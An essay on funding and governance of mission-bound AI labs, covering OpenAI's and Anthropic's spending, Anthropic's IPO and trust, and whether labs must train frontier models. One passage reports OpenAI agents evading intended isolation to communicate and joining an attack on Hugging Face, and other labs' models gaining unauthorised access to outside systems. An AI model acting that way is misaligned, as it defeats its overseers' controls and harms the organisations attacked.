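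A restriction on leaving would do less harm if it were short, paid and limited to the few people who can direct a lab's research or approve its releases. Six months would have been long enough to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Microsoft during the 2023 crisis. The lab's independent directors could waive the restriction for someone leaving over safety, though they might not want to help a critic. A safer version would exempt anyone whose new organisation accepted a mission at least as enforceable as the lab's. Anthropic might have failed that test as an ordinary Delaware PBC, but the exemption would have given its founders a good reason to choose a stronger legal structure.

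## The argument that binding rules would leave frontier training unfunded

Each of the three rules takes something away from investors, executives or founders, all of whom a lab depends on. The main objection is that a lab under such rules could no longer pay to train frontier models, and so could do little for its mission. OpenAI's lawyers made a large part of this argument to California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Without more money for computing and staff, they wrote, OpenAI "would be overtaken by far better funded for-profit enterprises".

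Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Training frontier models costs more than donors will give.
2. Investors must supply the rest.
3. Binding rules reduce what investors will supply.
4. The shortfall is large enough to push a lab off the frontier.
5. A lab that is off the frontier cannot serve its mission.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, but people often argue only as far as the third, because almost any rule that protects a mission leaves investors worse off in some way. A lab that raises $9 billion instead of $10 billion might still train much the same model.

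### What frontier training costs

People use "training cost" for at least three different sums. The smallest is the cost of the final training run, which produces the model that customers use. A larger one adds the cost of computing for experiments, abandoned models and generating synthetic training data. The largest also includes researchers' pay.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs for models it released. At that ratio, a budget that covers only final runs would pay for about a tenth of the computing a lab needs.

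OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, including pay, according to audited accounts that the Financial Times verified and Where's Your Ed At described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. TechSpot reported from the same documents that this spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion.

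Anthropic spent less in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that it spent about $4.1 billion on computing to train models and $2.7 billion to run them for customers. The $6.8 billion total is reasonably close to the $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's draft prospectus. That prospectus figure was three times the amount for 2024, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra, an investment research firm.

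| Organisation and period | What the money paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Final training runs | About $500 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | All computing for research and development | About $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | All research and development, including pay | $19.18 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Computing for training | About $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | All computing and infrastructure, including serving customers | $18.8 billion |
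| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | All computing for research and development | $216 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | All computing for research and development | $141 million |

Both American labs expect much larger bills. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's future commitments for computing came to $518 billion in the leaked draft and roughly $800 billion by late October 2026. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its computing would cost around $600 billion, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The labs may not spend all of this, but they are clearly not planning for costs to fall.

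However, Z.ai and MiniMax, the Chinese companies in the last two rows of the table, train capable models on a few per cent of OpenAI's budget. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can copy ideas that already work and skip many of the failed experiments. It can also train on a leading model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

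If copying saves on experiments, followers should put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. Z.ai's was only 12.3%, though, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Still, the Chinese budgets are small enough that a rich foundation could pay for a lab that trains models like MiniMax's, so the first premise applies only to labs at the frontier.

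### What donors have given

OpenAI's donors pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the lab had received $130 million by 2019, as Rose Chan Loui told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024). The pledge was less firm than it appeared. In emails that OpenAI published in March 2024, Musk had urged his co-founders to announce $1 billion because a figure near $100 million would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide, but gave about $38 million.

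At the rate OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, $130 million would last two and a half days, and the full $1 billion would last 19 days.

Some donors could fund a frontier lab, despite the disappointing response to OpenAI's appeal. Each of Anthropic's seven founders had shares worth about $14 billion in October 2026, enough to cover nearly nine months of OpenAI's research spending at its 2025 rate, and Musk or Jeff Bezos could pay for several years. But a lab that replaced its investors with one of these donors would depend on someone who could stop giving at any time, as Musk did in 2017.

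The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a better guide to what ordinary philanthropy can support. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started this Seattle nonprofit in 2014, and it still trains language models. It publishes the models along with their data and code, which the large labs do not do. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and the chip company Nvidia announced $152 million for an Ai2-led project to build open models for scientists. That is more than donors gave OpenAI in roughly its first three years, but OpenAI spent about $152 million on research every three days in 2025.

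Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in 2026. In November, Google agreed to give the institute about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The institute remains productive, and at the end of the month it announced a week of releases that included training tools and agents for scientific research. One of them, described in Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, searches the web to answer research questions and has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a frontier lab's models have.

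Ai2 does not try to match OpenAI, so its size partly reflects its own choices. Even so, the first premise is true by a wide margin, because nobody seems to have given any AI nonprofit a sum close to one year of frontier spending.

### Why OpenAI turned to investors in 2019

OpenAI's founders expected donations to be enough. According to OpenAI's lawyers, the board realised by 2018 that donations would fall short, because progress depended on computing power and the amount needed was rising exponentially. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years earlier. OpenAI set up the capped-profit company to fund computing power and competitive pay for engineers.

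The lawyers appear to have exaggerated at least once, when they wrote that the cost of developing GPT-3 ran "into the billions of dollars". OpenAI's donations and Microsoft's first $1 billion together came to about $1.13 billion, and OpenAI had not spent all of it on one model.

But people with strong reasons to dispute the lawyers' main point have agreed with it. In a December 2018 email, which OpenAI published in 2024, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the lab needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The evidence in *Musk v. Altman* included his earlier proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would have funded the lab by putting it inside a profit-making company. Chan Loui, who opposed OpenAI's later plan to end nonprofit control, agreed with Wiblin that a lab funded by donations would have become irrelevant.

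Investors were not entitled to the charity's research on any terms they liked just because OpenAI needed their money. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's board commissioned an independent valuation in 2019, and that the nonprofit received a capped stake in the new company equal to the value of what it handed over. They did not give the figure.

### Customers as a source of money

The second premise leaves out customers as a source of funding. OpenAI had almost no customers in 2018, so its choice then was between donors and investors, but by 2026 the leading labs had substantial sales.

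EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Sacra reported that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. Its customers were covering its current costs, but that doesn't show they could also cover its $800 billion of commitments.

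OpenAI was far from that point. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was more than $10.9 billion, even though revenue had grown by about half since the previous quarter (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). It was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). The total of $85 billion would be more than 600 times what donors gave it before 2019.

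So the second premise is true of OpenAI and of any new lab, which has to train a model before it can sell one. Anthropic no longer needs investors to cover its running costs, but it reached that position by spending investors' money.

### How each rule could reduce investment

A binding mission, a pay cap and a founder restriction would affect investors differently, and the third premise is more convincing for some of these rules than for others.

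Mission priority lowers the return investors can expect, because the lab may turn down profitable business. The expected loss is roughly the chance that the mission conflicts with profit, multiplied by the share of the company's value that investors would lose if it did. A 20% chance of losing half the company's value makes shares worth 10% less, so an investor who would have paid $100 million for a stake should pay $90 million.

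Most safety decisions would cost far less than that. If the lab in the virus example delayed its model for four months and lost the entire $2 billion, the loss would equal about 0.2% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Investors have more reason to fear a rare decision with enormous consequences, such as a board's refusal to sell its most capable system. A PBC's duty to balance profit against its mission seems to worry them very little. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that duty on its cover, and the company had already raised its $141 billion by the time it filed.

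A credible mission can also help a lab make money. In a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, former OpenAI employees called nonprofit control "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". OpenAI's own lawyers quoted those words with approval. If customers or staff value the promise, investors recover some of the money that binding rules cost them.

A pay cap would matter to investors mainly through its effect on staff. The cap itself saves them money, which is why shares in Israeli financial firms rose when parliament limited executives' pay. An AI investor might also welcome a cap on the chief executive's pay. A cap that covered researchers would worry investors much more, since researchers could leave for an uncapped competitor and the company might lose its value. So the third premise depends on whom the cap covers.

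Founder restrictions could stop some labs from being started, because a founder may not want to risk being barred from the field after a quarrel. Once a lab exists, its investors would probably like the restriction, since it makes the founders less likely to leave and start a rival. The rule could therefore reduce the number of mission-bound labs without making it harder for existing ones to raise money.

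### What a profit cap costs investors

A profit cap is the easiest form of mission priority to put a price on, because the contract states what investors give up. Suppose someone is thinking of investing $100 million in a new lab. There is a 90% chance that the lab fails and the stake becomes worthless, a 9% chance that it returns 10 times the money, and a 1% chance that it returns 500 times. For each dollar, the investor can expect:

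0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 500 = 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 dollars

If the lab caps returns at 100 times the investment, only the last outcome changes:

0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 dollars

The cap removes about two-thirds of the investor's expected return, although there is only a 1% chance that it will ever apply. What the investor loses goes to the nonprofit, which gains an expected $400 million on a $100 million investment.

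The investor can still expect to nearly double their money. Someone who needs an expected return of 1.5 times will invest on the original terms, while someone who needs 3 times will refuse to pay $100 million but may buy the same stake at a lower price.

Suppose the investor pays a price *P*. With the cap, the moderate success adds $90 million to the stake's expected value (a 9% chance of $1 billion), and the huge success adds *P* (a 1% chance of 100 times *P*). An investor who needs an expected value of 3 times the price will therefore pay $45 million, because 90 + *P* = 3*P*. Without the cap, the stake has an expected value of $590 million, and the same investor would pay a third of that, about $197 million.

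| Return the investor needs to expect | Price without a cap | Price with a cap of 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $393 million | $180 million |
| 2 times | $295 million | $90 million |
| 3 times | $197 million | $45 million |

All three investors still buy, but the lab makes a heavy sacrifice because it has to sell roughly two to four times as much of the company to raise the same amount.

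A lab can raise only so much by selling larger stakes. If the stake in this example is a tenth of the company, the most demanding investor would value the whole company at $450 million with the cap and nearly $2 billion without it. A lab that needed $1 billion could raise it from such investors only without the cap. Whether a cap ends investment or only makes it more expensive therefore depends on how much money the lab needs compared with what the capped company is worth.

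The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 1% chance of an enormous success. That chance shrinks as a company grows. OpenAI's investors valued it at $157 billion in October 2024. An investor who bought in at that price would make 100 times their money only if the company became worth at least $15.7 trillion, more than four times the value of any company at the time.

In a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025, the economist Luigi Zingales wrote of OpenAI that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". He is right about that cap, but it was the limit for OpenAI's first investors, and OpenAI had said it could set lower ones for later investors. A cap of five or ten times would have mattered a good deal in 2024, but OpenAI has not published the final terms.

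### OpenAI's conditional funding rounds

The best evidence for the third premise comes from two funding rounds in which OpenAI let investors attach conditions about its structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, and the investors could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In April 2025 it raised $40 billion, with $20 billion at risk if it did not restructure by the end of the year. So $26.6 billion of the $46.6 billion, or 57%, depended on restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers also said that "many potential investors" had declined to take part because of the existing structure.

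However, investors may ask for a condition they don't require, since they lose almost nothing by asking. They had even less reason to hold back when the company's managers wanted the same change, because a deadline from investors would help the managers persuade their own board and the attorneys general. The lawyers did not name the investors who had declined or say how much they might have invested, and they were writing to an official whose opposition could have stopped the deal.

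OpenAI's later fundraising is better evidence than the terms themselves. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept the promise of ordinary shares, and its fundraising continued. That September its chair promised that the new arrangement would let OpenAI "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission" with the nonprofit still in charge (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). In March 2026 it raised another $122 billion, TechSpot reported. Investors evidently did not require an end to nonprofit control, though they may have preferred it.

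The critics who wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025 argued, according to Obsolete, that investors' wish for a simpler capital structure was no reason to end the nonprofit's oversight.

Nobody ran the same test on the profit cap, because OpenAI removed it. OpenAI's lawyers objected that the old structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", which is at least partly a complaint about complexity. OpenAI might have satisfied some investors with ordinary shares and a single published ceiling on their value. Given the arithmetic above, others would surely have wanted a discount, but its size is unknown.

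The critics tend to skip a point in favour of the third premise. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and agreed to invest another $10 billion in 2023, while the nonprofit was in control and the cap was in place. Investors set conditions about restructuring in 2024, after the board had dismissed Altman. Earlier investors may have regarded the nonprofit's power as a formality until the dismissal showed that the directors were willing to use it. The dismissal may not be the whole explanation, because the sums had also become much larger, which would make any investor more careful. But if it contributed, then investors demand more in return for accepting a rule once they believe that somebody will enforce it.

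## Whether mission-bound labs can raise the money, and whether they need it

Anthropic went public in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The sale is the best test so far of what investors will accept from a mission-bound lab. Shareholders got almost no say in how the company is run, and trustees who are not supposed to have any stake in its profits can choose most of its board.

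### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has five seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office that October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
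- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The fifth seat was empty. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given their careers.

The trust owns a single special share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so they can elect the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors or replace some of them, but they could not stop the release themselves.

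Their majority is also less secure than it looks. For one of the trust's four directors, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and let Anthropic's employees decide by a vote. It can do the same if the trust decides to remove that director without alleging misconduct. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, describes this rule. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

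In October 2026 the trust did not have a working majority on the board. One of its four seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees could have secured a majority by filling the seat.

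It is hard to tell how easily anyone could take away the trust's power. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic described three ways to amend the arrangement. Two required the trustees' consent. The third, a "failsafe" for investors, let a large enough majority of stockholders act without that consent, and the required majority was to grow over time.

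The charter in force in early October 2026 had no such override, loops found, but the trust agreement, which was not public, could still have contained one. If the override survives and counts the founders' votes, outside investors could not use it without the founders' support. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure now takes substantial agreement among several parties.

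### What investors bought

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83*. Demand was strong enough for it to offer 980 million at $83, or about $81 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares and Anthropic sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale bought another 147 million shares from the company under an option.

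Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought a further $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total raised at nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. The private sale is weaker evidence of investors' confidence, because five of the seven buyers already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and $12.5 billion of the money replaced financing that Google and AMD had promised.

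The stock closed 17% above the offer price on its first day, the Associated Press reported, and at $88.91 the next day. It fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic has to balance their interests against its mission. The sale does not rule out such a discount, because nobody can know what investors would have paid for the same company without the trust. But it shows that a lab can raise an enormous sum while giving the buyers hardly any control.

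Anthropic warned in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. They may also miss out on a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have broken their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Public-benefit status is meant to leave directors free to refuse such an offer.

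Investors are used to founders with extra votes. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders also have a strong reason to want a high share price, since each founder's stake was worth roughly $20 billion at $83 a share. The trust is a more interesting concession from investors, because its trustees are supposed to gain nothing when the price rises.

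But Anthropic's investors did not have to accept anything like the three proposed rules. The company has no pay cap, and its directors have only a PBC's usual balancing duty, without OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety and security. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that the company would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too.

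The trust does not seem to have cost investors any money yet either. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". OpenAI's investors began to set conditions on its structure after its board dismissed Altman. If Anthropic's trustees ever replaced directors to delay a profitable model, the next share sale would be much better evidence of whether a mission-bound lab can raise money.

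Investors can also protect themselves without votes. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The trust's power over the board does not remove that pressure.

### How large a discount a lab could survive

Even if binding rules make investors pay less, the lab might still have enough money. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion shares to the public, including those the banks took, for roughly $92 billion before fees. At half the price, it would have received $46 billion. It already had $131 billion on hand, and about $71 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 2026. The two sums together would have covered those commitments more than twice, without counting any income from customers.

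Anthropic's funding is less secure in the longer term. Its commitments had reached roughly $900 billion by the time of the final prospectus, nearly all for computing. No plausible share sale could cover that, so the company is relying on continued revenue growth. A rule that made it refuse a lot of profitable work could hurt it far more than a lower share price.

A lab that gets a lower price for its shares can also raise the same amount by selling more of them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, so investors received about 14% of the company. If they had valued OpenAI at 20% less before the new money, it could have raised the same amount by selling about 17%. Existing shareholders would have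 owned a smaller part of the company, but OpenAI would have had just as much to spend on chips.

This was OpenAI's first big round after the restructuring agreements, and it raised more than two and a half times as much as the two conditional rounds before the agreements combined. The mission-only rule and the Foundation committee's power to halt a release were both in force by then, and investors evidently tolerated them. But investors had also received ordinary stock with no cap on its value, which many of them wanted, so the round does not show whether they would accept a profit cap or mission priority in every decision.

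OpenAI had less room for a shortfall than Anthropic. Amazon would pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only after certain conditions were met. Without that $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion, barely more than the $85 billion in cash that OpenAI expected to use in 2026 and 2027. If the rules had deterred the investors behind a third of the remaining money, OpenAI would have had to find others or scale back its plans.

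The fourth premise of the funding argument, that the shortfall would push a lab off the frontier, is therefore weak for a lab with strong sales and a lot of cash. It is stronger for a lab losing tens of billions of dollars a year, and strongest for a new lab with nothing to sell, especially under a profit cap.

### Using the Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. That is about ten times what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, but it doesn't by itself show that the charity could replace the investors.

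The Foundation's stake can't replace investors' money, because it consists of shares in the company, not cash. If the Foundation sold $20 billion of its shares and gave the money to the company for chips, investors would still have supplied the $20 billion. Selling the whole stake quickly would also push the price down, and even $200 billion is less than a quarter of the $856 billion OpenAI plans to spend on computing.

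The stake could, however, pay for a different lab. Selling 5% of it each year would give the Foundation about $10 billion a year, twice what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. A nonprofit lab with that budget could forbid its staff to own shares, cap executive pay and put its mission first in every decision, without an investor's permission. It might still struggle to hire researchers and would probably be somewhat behind the leaders, but it would be far richer than any AI charity so far.

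The Foundation's plans are less ambitious. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.5% of its stake. Not For Private Gain calls this slow, and notes that the law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year.

Anthropic has a similar but smaller resource. It put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, and these were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the fund can make charitable donations or support the company's mission in other ways. It could therefore in principle support safety research outside the company.

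### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Foundations have controlled large Danish companies for decades, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by the economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies.

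A company controlled by a foundation can still grow quickly. Novo Nordisk became Europe's most valuable company in 2023, thanks to its diabetes and weight-loss drugs, while its foundation held about 77% of the votes but only 28% of the shares. We can't infer from one company how fast the average foundation-owned company grows, and some may well grow more slowly because they borrow little.

Carlsberg's history is closer to the labs' problem. The Carlsberg Foundation's own rules used to require it to own more than half of the company's share capital, which limited how much new stock Carlsberg could sell. In 2007 the foundation lowered the requirement to a quarter but kept a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner (around $6 billion) from shareholders to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation solved the problem by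 giving up ownership while keeping control, and the OpenAI Foundation has done much the same.

The comparison is less helpful for labs that would put their mission ahead of profit. Most of these foundations received shares in businesses that were already profitable, and they benefit when the business earns more. In late 2025, after Novo Nordisk's sales growth disappointed investors, its foundation replaced the chair and several other directors to seek a faster commercial recovery. Outside shareholders have little to fear from a foundation like that, but they might be much more nervous about one that would replace the board for pursuing too much profit from a dangerous product.

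### Why labs say they need frontier models

The last premise is that a lab must be at the frontier to serve its mission. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argued in more detail in a 2023 essay on its safety views that some dangers may appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones, so researchers who study small models could miss the most important problems.

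The July 2026 hack supports this. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate although the company had meant to isolate them, and around 700 took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Researchers with only weak models probably could not have observed such an incident, though they could have imagined one. But frontier work can also cause these incidents, and this attack would not have happened if OpenAI had not been training and testing those models. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

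Researchers can study a frontier model without training one. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the hack within weeks. They depended on OpenAI for access, and a company can refuse or limit access. A law that guaranteed access to qualified outsiders would solve much of this problem for a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier lab.

The labs also say they need frontier models to have influence. Governments consult companies that make important products, and competitors copy methods that work. This is plausible, but Yoshua Bengio has chaired a major international report on AI safety without running a frontier lab. He is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, though, and a small charity might not get the same hearing.

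A third argument is that if careful labs drop out, careless ones may set the pace. This holds only if the lab is more careful than its rivals and its presence doesn't make them hurry. It is also the easiest argument to abuse, because every lab can make it about every other lab. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its filing, describes using AI to speed up AI research as central to its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A company in that position may find it very hard to slow down for safety, which was the reason for wanting a careful lab at the frontier.

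### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's mission does not require it to build AGI itself. Greg Brockman once said that its goal was to make sure that AGI went well for the world, not to be the one to build it. Not For Private Gain makes the same distinction and criticizes the company for sometimes describing its mission as building AGI.

The charter promises that the lab will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and will help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The promise is meant to prevent a late race in which nobody has time for safety precautions. A lab that kept this promise would leave the frontier to serve its mission.

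OpenAI still publishes the charter, as the restructuring agreements require, but has given little public sign of how it now regards this promise. The timing is awkward because Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI is that close, a rival may be too. OpenAI could argue that no rival is careful enough to deserve its help, and the charter leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

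It is also unclear whether its directors could keep the promise if they wanted to, because the agreements don't define "safety and security". If stopping counts as a safety and security issue, the directors may consider only the mission. Otherwise they must weigh it against the interests of shareholders who have invested well over $100 billion and would lose a great deal. A short clause could put this decision under the mission-only rule, but investors would then have good reason to ask for a discount.

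### LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. OpenAI spent that much on research and development roughly every 14 hours in 2025. LawZero can work with so little because it has a different aim. Most leading labs are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions, while LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

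LawZero's early research needs to show that the method works, which it can do at a modest scale, starting from models that other people have released for free. But Bengio told the Guardian that the guardrail would have to be at least as smart as the agent it was watching, and that he hoped a successful demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a frontier-scale version. So LawZero has only postponed the funding problem. If the method works, someone with a frontier budget will have to adopt it, though that need not be LawZero.

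### Which missions need the frontier

The answer depends on what a lab has promised to do.

| Mission | Does the lab have to train frontier models? |
|---|---|
| Build AGI before less careful rivals do | Yes |
| Show that a safer product can win customers | Yes, or stay close behind |
| Study how the most capable models go wrong | No, if it can get full access to other labs' models |
| Invent a safer kind of AI | Not at first, but someone may have to later |
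| Give scientists open models and tools, as Ai2 does | No |
| Make sure that AGI benefits everyone | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's stated benefit, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI, comes closest to requiring frontier-level spending, because advanced AI is expensive to develop. But "advanced" need not mean the most advanced, and a company six months behind the leader could still meet the description.

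OpenAI's mission is in the last row, so falling behind would not by itself be a failure. It would make the Foundation less useful in one respect, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt only OpenAI's models, and that power matters much less if the dangerous models belong to another developer. The Foundation could prepare for this by selling some of its shares while they are worth a lot. It would still control the board, and it would have money for the mission even if OpenAI fell behind.
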